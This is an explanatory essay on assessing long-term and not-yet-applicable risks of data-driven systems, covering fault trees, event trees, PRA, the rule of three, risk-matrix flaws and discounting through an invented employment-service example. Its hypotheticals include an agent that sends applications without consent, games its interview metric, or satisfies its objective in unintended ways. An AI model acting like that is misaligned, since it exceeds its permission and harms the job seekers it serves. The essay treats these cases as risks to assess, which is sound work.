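# Assessing long-term and not-yet-applicable risks of data-driven systems

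## The standard procedure and two kinds of risk it handles badly

Risk assessment means working out, before making a decision, what harm it could cause and how seriously to take that harm. Engineers developed many of its methods for machines and industrial plants whose parts they could list and whose failures they could count. Organisations now apply them to data-driven systems, whose outputs depend on patterns learned or computed from data. These systems range from ranking algorithms to general-purpose AI models. The methods handle two kinds of harm from them poorly: harms that build up over years, and harms that cannot happen until the system or its use changes.

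### What a risk is

A definition in wide use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? Each scenario on the analyst's list then has three entries, a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

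R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix on practice at Japanese and American nuclear plants, gives this working definition and notes that the nuclear industry and its US regulator in particular rely on it.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shortening of the definition to "probability times consequence". A one-in-ten chance of harming ten people and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harming ten thousand both give one expected victim, yet hardly anyone would manage the two in the same way. So Kaplan and Garrick say probability *and* consequence, and they keep the list of scenarios. The analyst can sort this list by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario, to get a curve that shows the chance of harm at least as large as any given level.

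Probability here means a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, which an analyst can have even about an event that has never occurred. Without this distinction, an analyst could say little about either of the two kinds of harm that the standard procedure handles badly, because there is no useful count of past cases for either.

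A hazard is a source of possible harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but a great risk to someone in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on a liner. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses a finer division from disaster research, in which a risk exists only where three components are present: a hazard, exposure (the people, assets or institutions that the hazard can reach) and vulnerability (how susceptible those are to its effects). A volcano on an empty island is a hazard, but it poses no risk, at least until people settle there and are exposed to it.

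The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, set this definition aside for advanced AI because it is meant for managing an organisation, whereas the harms that concern them also fall on society. They prefer the definition from product safety, the probability of harm combined with its severity. The choice of definition affects whose harms are listed. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, found that only one of the twelve software risks in an older catalogue concerned users, society or the environment, and that only two of the sixty-four in another concerned users. Nearly all the others threatened the project or the organisation behind it.

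### The usual steps, on an invented example

Many assessors follow the order of work in ISO's guidelines *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000. The organisation first settles the scope and the criteria by which it will judge. It then follows five core steps: identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them, treat them, and monitor the result. ISO does not offer the guidelines for certification. It confirmed the text in 2023, and a third edition is in committee draft.

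The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the steps. A public employment service runs a system that gives employers a ranked list of job seekers for each vacancy they post. The system learns how to rank candidates partly from those employers picked in the past. It produces 200,000 rankings a year. In three years, or 600,000 rankings, the service has recorded no serious harm.

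The first example is an ordinary fault. Every night the system imports applicant data from another agency, and sometimes the qualifications field arrives empty, so qualified people drop down the lists. Identification means recording this as something that could go wrong. Analysis means estimating how often a faulty import would reach employers and how many people would lose a chance of work. In the evaluation, the assessor compares that estimate with the criteria and decides whether the service can tolerate the risk. For treatment, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which the UK government published in September for the public sector, offers four options: avoid the exposure, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to manage it, or accept it. Monitoring means checking whether the estimate and the treatment still hold. The service records all this in a risk register, which lists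 an organisation's risks with their ratings, owners and treatment.

ISO 31000 leaves open how to do the analysis. Five techniques cover most of what an assessor will meet.

A risk matrix is a grid that rates a risk by a likelihood class and a severity class. In the UK toolkit, the likelihood classes run from 1 ("rare", below 5%) to 5 ("almost certain", above 80%). Impact also runs from 1 to 5, and the risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact. Touzet and colleagues describe how the UK's National Risk Register also uses a matrix, which lets officials compare pandemics and cyber attacks on one page.

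In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and records how each part can fail, why, how the failure would affect the rest of the system, and what would prevent it or reduce its effects. For the nightly import, the analyst might write that the qualifications field could be empty because the other agency changed its file format, that qualified applicants would then be ranked too low, and that comparing each file with the previous night's would help catch the problem. In a common extension, the analyst also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection in order to rank the failures.

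A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event. The analyst puts this event at the top and traces it down to its causes through AND gates, where all the causes must occur together, and OR gates, where any one is enough. Suppose the top event is the service's automatic check missing a faulty import. Either somebody has switched the check off for maintenance (probability 0.02) or the check does not cover that type of fault (0.03). An OR gate connects these causes, so their probabilities add up to about 0.05.

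An event tree starts from a single initiating event and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Here the initiating event is a faulty import, which happens twice a year. The automatic check misses 5% of faulty imports, and a weekly staff review misses 20% of the faulty imports that the check misses. Both safeguards therefore fail 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years.

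Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the last two methods. It estimates the risk of a complex system from the probabilities of the steps in its accident sequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it for power reactors. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains that analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event, use a fault tree for each branching point, and sum the frequencies of all sequences that end in damage to the reactor core. In two further levels of analysis, they estimate the release of radioactivity and then the resulting injuries and land contamination. The employment service could do the same on a small scale, with its 0.02 a year as one term in the sum. If the probability is taken over one year, the faulty import would fall in the lowest likelihood class of the UK toolkit's matrix. With an impact of 4, it would score 4 out of a possible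 25.

### Harms that come late and harms that cannot start yet

These techniques work well for the faulty import because all the conditions for it to cause harm already exist and its effect shows within days. Assessments tend to focus on such cases. In *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices*, a study of internet-connected fridges, Buchmann (2026) observes that risk analyses typically look at the current situation. AI assessments face an added difficulty, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems and were written for narrow ones.

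A long-term risk is a possible harm that builds up or arrives years after the decision that causes it. Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024) note in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* that the European Union's AI Act asks for attention both to health, where one person may be harmed quickly, and to democracy, where the relevant processes may take decades and affect millions of people in subtle ways. Fariba Karimi, a co-author, adds in AlphaGalileo's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess A.I. Risks* that long-term risks "are not the linear combination of short-term risks". That holds where earlier harm makes later harm worse, but the long-term harm from a small fee wrongly charged every month can be calculated by adding up the charges.

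A not-yet-applicable risk is a possible harm that cannot occur today because at least one precondition is unmet. A precondition is a capability, permission, scale of use or exposure that the harm requires. Touzet and colleagues want every well-formed scenario to state its preconditions, along with the hazard, the intermediate events, the safeguards and the final harm. In a fault tree, the unmet precondition is an input to an AND gate, and that input is currently false. The top event of a fault tree can be a failure that has never been observed. Among earlier uses of the classical methods on AI, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) lists fault trees and event trees for a takeover by a superintelligent system.

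A harm can be long-term, not yet applicable, both or neither, because the first depends on how long the harm takes to arrive and the second on whether it can start at all.

Neither: a system that sorts images of skin lesions can make a wrong diagnosis today, even if it is more accurate than a doctor, which is an example from Zanotti and colleagues. A false alarm can lead to a needless operation within weeks. (A missed cancer may take years to show, so the same classifier can also produce a long-term harm. It is the harm that belongs in a category, and one system may have harms in several.)

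Some risks are long-term but already applicable, such as the effect of algorithms on the visibility of minorities, which Kondor and colleagues discuss. This effect can start with the first ranking and still be too small to notice a year later.

A risk can be not yet applicable without being long-term. Buchmann found no threatening harm from a smart fridge in a home, where the worst likely outcome is spoiled food and a ruined appliance, but he adds that the assessment could differ if a hospital kept medicines in one. The missing precondition is exposure, because no patient depends on the fridge yet. Once it holds medicines, a cooling failure could hurt a patient within days.

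One of Buchmann's motivating examples involves both kinds of risk. Tens of thousands of internet radios stopped working without warning when the company behind the service they depended on closed down. The harm could not occur on the day of purchase, because the company was still in business, and it reached the owners well after they had decided to buy. A radio is hardly a data-driven system, but a ranking system that depends on an outside supplier's model carries the same risks.

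Buchmann's method shows why it is useful to separate the two properties. He adds a condition to his catalogue only if it is absent at purchase, and he considers a service life of more than ten years. This suits his question, which is what a buyer cannot foresee in the shop, but it also puts everything he collects in the "both" group. His catalogue would exclude a harm that starts on the first day and grows slowly, so anyone who used it as a full list of long-term risks would miss that harm.

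The employment service has one risk of each kind. Risk A is that a minority group slowly loses visibility. Employers pick somewhat fewer of its members, the system learns from those picks and ranks similar candidates lower, and employers then see fewer of them and pick fewer still. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs change the data or behaviour that later shape its outputs. All its preconditions have been met since the system went live. The loop can operate without an identifiable error in any single ranking, which is one reason why three years without a recorded serious harm are weak evidence about this risk.

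Risk B depends on an upgrade that the service is planning. The upgrade will let an agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, send applications on a job seeker's behalf, and the agent may act beyond its authority. It might apply in the name of someone who never agreed, for example to a firm where a friend of that person's current manager sits on the hiring panel. This could cause harm the same afternoon. It cannot happen today because the system has no permission to send anything, and the service has marked Risk B "not applicable" on its assessment form.

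### Three things that "not applicable" can mean

The entry "not applicable" is true of the current system, but it is still the wrong entry. If a form has only one box for "not applicable", assessors are likely to use it for three different situations.

| Situation | State of the preconditions | Case at the employment service | What three years without serious harm show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | At least one is missing, and no foreseeable change would supply it | Injury from a moving part; the system is software and has none | Nothing, and the assessor needs nothing |
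| Not yet applicable | At least one is missing, and a foreseeable change would supply it | Risk B | Nothing |
| Possible but not yet observed | All are met, but there is no case on record | A faulty import slips past both safeguards and costs people jobs | A little: a very frequent failure would probably have shown |

Assessors need the first entry, or their lists would never end. Tan and colleagues offer a rule for when to use it. They divide risks into first-order risks, which come from choices in a system's conception, design and implementation, and second-order risks, which come from the consequences of the system's interaction with the world. If a system is not vulnerable to a given first-order risk, the assessor may safely drop the second-order risks that depend on it. The rule is sound for the design being assessed, but its exclusions hold only while that design stays the same, and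 the employment service is about to change its design.

The border between "not applicable" and "not yet applicable" depends on which changes the assessor counts as foreseeable. A planned upgrade with a date clearly counts, and a feature that a competitor already sells probably should. Careful assessors may well disagree about more remote changes, but they can at least write down which ones they considered.

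Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" category to the list of scenarios for everything the analyst has not thought of. They point out that the analyst always has one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. The value of that evidence depends on whether the scenario had a chance to happen. The undetected import fault could have happened on any night of the three years. At 0.02 a year, the expected number of such faults in that time is 0.06, so a clean record is unsurprising, but the record would have looked different if the fault struck every month. Risk B could not have happened, because none of the 600,000 rankings involved an agent with permission to send an application. The assessor would learn nothing more about what such an agent will do from another 600 million rankings of the same kind.

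A likelihood scale can also make a risk that does not yet apply look like an unlikely one. The lowest class in the UK toolkit is "rare", defined as highly unlikely to occur. An assessor who wants to keep Risk B on the list and must choose one of the five classes will probably choose that one. The register then shows a low probability for an event whose probability is zero until the upgrade and unknown afterwards. The toolkit suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model is updated, which might catch Risk B if whoever installs the agent considers a new permission an update to the model.

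## Where the standard methods fail

### What a clean record proves

An assessor at the employment service will probably turn first to its record, because 600,000 rankings without a serious harm look like good evidence. There is a standard way to work out how much they prove. Suppose that every ranking has the same probability p of causing a serious harm, whatever happened in the others. The probability that n rankings all pass without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the assessor rules out every value of p at which the record would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

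(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n) therefore gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they had not yet seen a disaster in a series of more than 30 patients.

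For the service, the upper bound is 3/600,000, or five serious harms per million rankings. At 200,000 rankings a year, that is one serious harm a year. The event tree's estimate for an undetected import fault was one in fifty years. Three years without a serious harm are consistent with that estimate, but also with a rate fifty times as high.

Counting the trials differently does not lower the yearly limit. An import fault spoils a whole night's rankings at once, so the rankings are not independent, and the assessor should count the roughly 1,095 nights instead. The limit is then 3/1,095 per night, which is again one a year. As long as the rate stays constant, only more years of operation can lower the yearly limit.

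A clean record can still be strong evidence about frequent harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test should raise the odds that harm occurs at half a given rate rather than at the full rate. A clean result on 520 test prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. For the service, the same calculation favours a rate of one undetected import fault in 50 years over one in 25 by a factor of only 1.06. Kaur also audited eight AI test suites and concludes that they are adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

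Assessors can also wrongly treat the upper limit as an estimate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that a bound of this kind is not a measurement. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours using 3/n as the frequency of side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are. A trial of 300 people gives 1%, even for a reaction that affects one person in a million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later decisions. If the service entered "one a year" for its import fault, it would give that fault fifty times as much weight as it would using the event tree's estimate, probably at the expense of some other risk.

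For Risk A, the slow loss of visibility for a minority group, the calculation fails completely. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the search was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A log of faults and complaints would barely show a group slipping down the lists. If a log catches only a fraction d of the harms, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). If it catches one in ten, the service could have had up to ten harms a year, and as d approaches zero the limit grows without bound.

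The 600,000 rankings count as only one trial of Risk A, because each one adds to the data behind later ones and together they form the history of one labour market. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.95. Even that limit is optimistic, because the trial is still running.

Risk B, the agent that exceeds its authority, has had zero relevant trials. Since (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every p, the clean record does not rule out any value of p.

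Better statistics cannot fix this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) presents a method for testing a system until the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure is acceptably small. The developer recalculates an upper limit on that chance after every session and stops once that limit is low enough. An ordinary limit for a fixed number of trials does not allow this, because a developer who keeps checking will sometimes stop on a lucky run. On a collection of real coding-agent sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%.

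The method can allow for tasks becoming more or less common after release if the tester knows how the mix will change and the ratio of each task's new frequency to its frequency in testing has an upper limit. Applications sent by an agent do not occur now but will be common after the service's upgrade, so calculating their ratio would require dividing by zero. Li and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, as "hopeless" because past trials then carry no information about future ones.

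### How a risk matrix reverses priorities

Because the record is of so little use, the assessor may fall back on judgement and a risk matrix. Suppose the service uses the UK toolkit's matrix to compare two further risks, the theft of its whole applicant database and a short outage at a supplier. The losses and the impact scale are invented for this example, and the scale puts the theft in class 5 and the outage in class 2.

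| | Theft of the database | Supplier outage |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 1% | 60% |
| Likelihood class | 1 | 4 |
| Loss | 100 million | 50,000 |
| Impact class | 5 | 2 |
| Matrix score | 5 | 8 |
| Expected loss per year | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |

The outage ranks above the theft, although the expected loss from the theft is 33 times as large, because the scoring understates the difference in cost far more than the difference in likelihood. A theft costs 2,000 times as much as an outage, but its impact class is only 2.5 times as high. An outage is 60 times as likely as a theft, and its likelihood class is 4 times as high.

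Kaplan and Garrick objected to expected loss because it can rank a catastrophe equal to a nuisance. Their objection does not justify the matrix's ranking here, which places the catastrophe below the nuisance.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, traces the fault to the use of ordinal class numbers, which give only an order, like places in a race. A class 4 risk is more likely than a class 2 risk, but not necessarily twice as likely, so the product of two classes has no definite meaning. The classes also hide differences. On the toolkit's scale, a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance are both "rare", although the first is 40,000 times the second. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns against qualitative ranking for this reason when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

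*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the standard critique of the method, finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox shows that a matrix can then lead to decisions worse than random ones. An assessor who makes a register of everyday faults more complete by adding remote catastrophes produces this pattern and makes the matrix less reliable.

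The standard methods handle both kinds of risk badly, but in different ways. If an assessor puts Risk B in the lowest likelihood class, its score cannot exceed 5, whatever the agent might do. It will always rank below an event with likelihood 2 and impact 3, which scores 6.

Harms that build up can be underrated because each instance looks negligible. Krisper retells an example from Cox that compares how an American military standard would rate two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small leak would be rated negligible in severity and get a medium score overall, while the large one would get a high score. Over a week, however, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the large one loses ten. Risk A is similar. Placing one candidate a few places too low in one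 list is a trivial harm, and a matrix that rates single events does not rate the combined harm of several hundred thousand of them.

If every class on both scales covers a tenfold range, the assessor can fix part of this by adding the class numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities. The theft of the database would then correctly rank above the outage. But two risks in the same cell could still differ by a factor of almost 100, and the assessor would still need a probability for Risk B.

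Critics disagree about what to do with risk matrices. Cox advises using them with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating. Krisper would replace them with ranges and probability distributions. A matrix is useful as a one-page display, but it is much harder to defend as a way to decide which risks get money. The case against it seems strong for a register that mixes daily faults with late or future harms.

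### Lists of failures and separable parts

Fault trees and FMEA need no matrix, but the analyst must be able to list the ways the system can fail. To calculate anything, the analyst also needs measured failure rates for the system's parts.

The nightly import meets both demands. A file has a known set of fields, each field can be missing or wrong, and the service can count how often this happens. An agent that sends applications can fail in too many ways for such a short list. For example, it might apply to the right employer for the wrong vacancy, mention a health condition in a covering letter, or accept an interview on a day when the applicant is in hospital. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify failures in advance. They consider the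 method a poor fit for systems that operate in open-ended environments, at least without major changes.

The coding-agent data that Li and colleagues used illustrate how long a list of failure types can get. From 5,001 sessions, they took 1,033 that looked like failures and had an AI model describe what went wrong in each. Grouping similar descriptions left 538 kinds of failure, so a typical kind occurred only once or twice. A coarser grouping would have produced fewer kinds, but an analyst who had studied the first few hundred failures would still have kept finding new kinds. In Kaplan and Garrick's scheme, these belong to the "other" category, for which an ordinary fault tree has no branch.

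Methods that need separable parts are also hard to apply to modern neural networks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares AI with a power grid. An engineer can draw the grid's generators, transformers and breakers, see how they connect, and combine their known failure rates into a rate for the whole grid. In a neural network, a very large number of learned values produce each output together, so nobody can assign a failure rate to any one of them. In Risk A, every part works as its designers intended, so a part-by-part analysis would find no failures to record.

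Even where parts exist, they may fail together. The service's event tree multiplied the automatic check's 5% miss rate by the staff review's 20%. That was correct because the 20% referred to faults that the check had missed. Had the service measured the 20% on all faulty imports, multiplying would have required assuming that the two safeguards fail independently. *R-BED* gives bounds for when the relationship between the failures is unknown. If a and b are the separate failure probabilities, the probability that both fail lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and the smaller of a and b. With the service's figures, that range is zero to 5%, so there could be up to one undetected fault in ten years, rather than the one in fifty that multiplying gives.

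This matters more when the safeguards also depend on AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, point out that products built on the same underlying model can inherit the same defects, so their failures may be correlated. If the service replaced its weekly staff review with a model from the supplier that also provides the automatic check, the two might well miss the same faults. The number of possible dependencies grows quickly as parameters are added to a risk model. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be correlated, while one with ten has 45. They add that most current models assume independence, usually without justification.

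Still, a data-driven system consists largely of ordinary software. Risk B occurs only if the agent produces an application that nobody authorised and the consent check lets it through. Programmers can test the consent check thousands of times and estimate how often it fails. The fault tree is therefore sound for that branch, and only the agent's failure rate is missing. An assessor who rejected fault trees outright because of the neural network would lose this usable part of the analysis.

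### One look at a system that changes

Fault trees and event trees run in one direction, so they cannot represent the loop in Risk A, where rankings affect employers' picks and those picks affect later rankings. Bayesian networks are more flexible, using arrows to show which variables depend on which, but Jackson and colleagues note that they cannot represent loops without extensions. A model that follows the loop through time can represent it, and a later section presents one.

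Such loops are common in data-driven systems. Kolt and colleagues describe algorithms that predict house prices, influence the prices buyers and sellers agree on, and then use those prices for the next prediction. Recommender systems offer users more of what they have already chosen, which strengthens the preference. An assessor who examines either system on a single day can measure only its error on that day. Two ranking systems might show the same small gap between groups and pass the same audit, even though the gap is stable in one and widens every month in the other.

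Repeated audits help, since a gap that grows in five consecutive audits is hard to dismiss, but only if someone compares the audits with each other. An assessor who checks each one against a fixed tolerance will report five passes and then a failure. Repeated audits also cannot show by themselves whether the system is causing the trend or the labour market is changing for other reasons, and part of the harm has already happened by the time the trend is clear.

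Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, that Kaplan and Garrick's three questions assume a system with clear boundaries, traceable consequences and quantifiable uncertainties. They add questions, including over what period the harm may develop and how an intervention might change the system. They also sort methods into tiers by what the methods can handle. A method from the lowest tier can estimate the damage when a tsunami hits a row of bridges, because the wave causes all of it directly. It cannot handle consequences that spread from one system to another and then alter the conditions for the next event.

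The question about interventions applies to the obvious remedy for Risk A. Suppose the service reserves one of the top ten places on every list for a candidate from the affected group. Some employers may learn to skip that place. The system would then learn from more lists on which employers passed over a highly ranked member of the group. Whether this would happen has to be tested, but an assessor who treats the remedy as a fixed reduction in risk has assumed that it won't.

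Adaptation also affects Risk B. Today job seekers write their own applications, and employers read them knowing that each one took some effort. Once agents can send applications, job seekers might apply to hundreds of firms, and the firms might respond with automatic filters. An estimate based on present behaviour would then understate both the number of applications and the number of people a mistake can affect. Paz (2025) argues more generally in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that a system rated "low-risk" can become high-risk without any technical change if the incentives around its use change. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can itself develop new ways to fail, for example by satisfying its objective in a way its designers did not expect. On that view, its failure rate varies over time, so no single number describes it.

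### Short periods and discounting

Even with a good estimate of a long-term harm, an assessment can give it almost no weight against present costs. The simplest cause is a short review period. If the service assesses its systems only for the three years until the next contract, a harm in year 30 is left out, however large or certain it is.

The likelihood also depends on the period. The database theft has a 1% chance each year. If that chance stays the same, the probability of at least one theft over 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. On the toolkit's scale, the same risk is "rare" over one year and far from rare over thirty, so a register is ambiguous unless it states the period for each rating.

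Discounting reduces late harms more gradually. An analyst who wants to compare sums of money at different dates converts them to a present value:

present value = X / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here X is the loss, t the number of years until it occurs, and r the discount rate. A loss of 100 million in 30 years has a present value of 35.6 million at a rate of 3.5%, and of 13.1 million at 7%. A measure that costs 20 million now and would certainly prevent the loss is therefore well worth buying at 3.5% but not at 7%.

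The usual argument for a high discount rate is that money can earn a return elsewhere. If investments return 7%, the service could set aside 13.1 million today and have 100 million when the harm arrives. This works only if money can make up for the harm and somebody sets the money aside and keeps it invested for 30 years. The argument is reasonable for replacing a computer centre, but much less convincing for people who spent their working lives in worse jobs than they could have had.

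Economists disagree about the discount rate, and only part of the disagreement is about facts. A common formula for the rate society should use is r = δ + ηg, where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, η is how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is how much less the analyst counts a harm merely because it comes later. Two analysts who both expect 2% growth can still assign very different present values to a loss of 100 million in 30 years. If one chooses η = 1 and δ = 0, the rate is 2% and the present value is 55 million. If the other chooses η = 2 and δ = 1.5%, the rate is 5.5% and the present value is 20 million.

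Opponents of a positive δ argue that losing a career in thirty years matters as much to the person concerned as losing one today. Defenders reply that people prefer earlier benefits, as their saving and borrowing show, and that a public body should respect this preference. That reply is stronger when people postpone their own consumption than when a decision imposes the harm on others. The ηg term raises a further problem for Risk A. It gives later losses less weight because the people who bear them are expected to be richer, but a group that has been losing access to jobs for decades may have had little share in the growth.

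If an analyst cannot settle on a discount rate, averaging the present values is more defensible than averaging the rates, because the decision uses the present values. If 3.5% and 7% are equally plausible, the average present value of the loss is 24.4 million, which corresponds to a rate of 4.8% rather than the 5.25% average of the two rates. For a loss in 100 years, the same procedure gives 4.2%. The further away the harm is, the closer the effective rate comes to the lowest one in the range, which is a reason to discount very late harms at a falling rate.

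Discounting mainly affects long-term risks. It barely changes the weight given to Risk B, which could cause harm on the day of the upgrade. But a short review period that ends a month before the upgrade would leave Risk B out of the assessment entirely.

### What probabilistic risk assessment can do without accident data

PRA's history suggests that it can deal with events that have never happened. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, had almost no record of severe accidents at nuclear power plants to draw on, so its analysts worked from smaller, observable events. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Wisakanto and colleagues, who have since adapted PRA to AI, say that assessing rare and severe events with limited data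 is one of PRA's traditional strengths.

The rule of three shows how much testing this procedure saves. Suppose an accident requires two pumps to fail at the same moment, and each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. To establish this by direct observation, an engineer would need about three million attempts without a joint failure. Measuring the separate rates takes only several thousand tests of each pump, and the engineer can then combine them using the structure of the plant, which is known from the drawings.

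Most of the gain comes from assuming that the pumps fail independently, which can be wrong. If they share a power supply, the probability that both fail could be as high as one in 1,000. A result of one in a million also leaves out the chance that the analysis is mistaken, which may be much greater. These are serious problems for nuclear engineers too, but they have not made the method useless. The absence of accidents therefore does not by itself rule out a useful PRA of an AI system. Its value depends on whether the assessor has the other things the nuclear analysts could rely on.

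The standard methods need data on components. When a type of pump has been running in many plants for years, its failures in one plant help predict failures in another. The employment service has comparable data on its imports and could obtain them for its consent check, but it has none on the agent's tendency to act without authority. It could produce some before the upgrade by letting the agent prepare applications that nobody sends, much as an engineer tests a pump before installing it. The resulting rate would hold for the tasks in the test, but Kaur lists a separate condition for any safety test, which is that its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use. This condition is harder to meet for the agent than for a pump, which handles much the same water everywhere, because job seekers will give the agent instructions that no tester thought of.

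The other is a stable design. A failure rate describes one version of a system, and a reactor keeps the same cooling system for much longer than a month. If the service retrained its ranking model monthly, each version would produce about 16,700 rankings before it was replaced. Applied to a single version, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 180 serious harms per million rankings, compared with five per million for the whole record. This raises the limit from one serious harm a year to 36.

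This treats each version as a new system, which is too strict. Consecutive versions learn from mostly the same data and usually behave alike, so the older version's record still has some value. How much depends on how similar the versions are in the ways that matter for the harm, and the assessor has to argue for that similarity separately each time. A new permission reduces the older record's value more than retraining does, even if the ranking model stays the same.

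With a fixed version of the agent and a realistic set of test tasks, the service could fill in most of a fault tree for Risk B, and the tree would show which number was still missing. Jackson and colleagues see value in building such a model even before anyone can quantify it, because the work exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. But a fault tree starts from a top event that the analyst has named, so it has this value only for harms that somebody has already thought of.

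## Finding harms that have not happened

A fault that has already occurred usually leaves an entry in the employment service's log. Risk A has left hardly any entries and Risk B has left none, so the assessor has to search for such harms deliberately.

### What a search can reach

Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks by whether the assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. People often call the resulting grid a Rumsfeld matrix, after the US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns" in 2002. Here it is with cases from the employment service:

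| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand it** | Known known: a faulty nightly import | Unknown known: recruiters often phone an applicant's present manager, as any job seeker could have told the assessor |
| **Do not understand it** | Known unknown: what the agent will do with a vague instruction | Unknown unknown: nobody can give an example |

The cells describe what the assessor knows, so a risk can move between cells without itself changing. An unknown known moves as soon as the assessor talks to the right person, so this cell is probably the easiest to search. Known unknowns need scenarios and tests, because conversation will not settle how the agent behaves. For unknown unknowns, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeated assessments and an ample margin in the final estimate, while Kondor and colleagues doubt that a risk assessment can reveal much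 about them.

### Going through the system aspect by aspect

The PRA for AI framework of Wisakanto and colleagues begins with a description of the system under four headings. Capabilities are the tasks it can perform. Domain knowledge is the subjects it has information about. Affordances are the inputs, permissions and surroundings that let it act, and impact domains are the areas of life it affects. Each heading is divided into narrower categories and then into individual hazards. These hazards are only examples, and the assessor has to add the ones that fit the system.

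The service's planned agent will be able to read vacancies, write letters and retry after an error. It will have information about employment law and about each applicant's work history, health and current employer. Its affordances will include permission to send applications, access to the applicant database and unsupervised operation at night. It will mainly affect people's income and privacy, and employers' trust in applications sent through the service.

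For each entry, the assessor asks what harm could follow if the system does this well and what harm could follow if it does it badly. An incompetent agent might confuse two applicants with the same name. Because the service measures its success by interviews, a competent agent might find that more applications lead to more interviews and start applying on behalf of people who only wanted advice. Competence and incompetence can also combine, as when the agent writes a persuasive letter around a false statement. Standard measures such as accuracy and robustness detect much of the incompetence. An assessor who looks only for errors would miss the harms from competence, which are harder to foresee and which Wisakanto and colleagues expect to be larger.

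In another exercise, bottleneck analysis, assessors raise one entry to the highest level plausible for this system and hold everything else fixed. If staff can read 400 applications a week, for example, the risk changes in kind once the agent sends more than that. Below that number, the permission to send applications mainly gives staff more to read. Above it, some applications go out that no person has seen, and the agent can repeat one misread instruction all weekend.

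The assessor also looks at entries in combination. Information about a person's present employer is harmless if the agent cannot send anything, and permission to send is less dangerous without that information. An agent with both could reveal the person's job search to their employer. Twelve entries make 66 pairs, which a small team can check. They also make 220 groups of three, and for those Wisakanto and colleagues suggest collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

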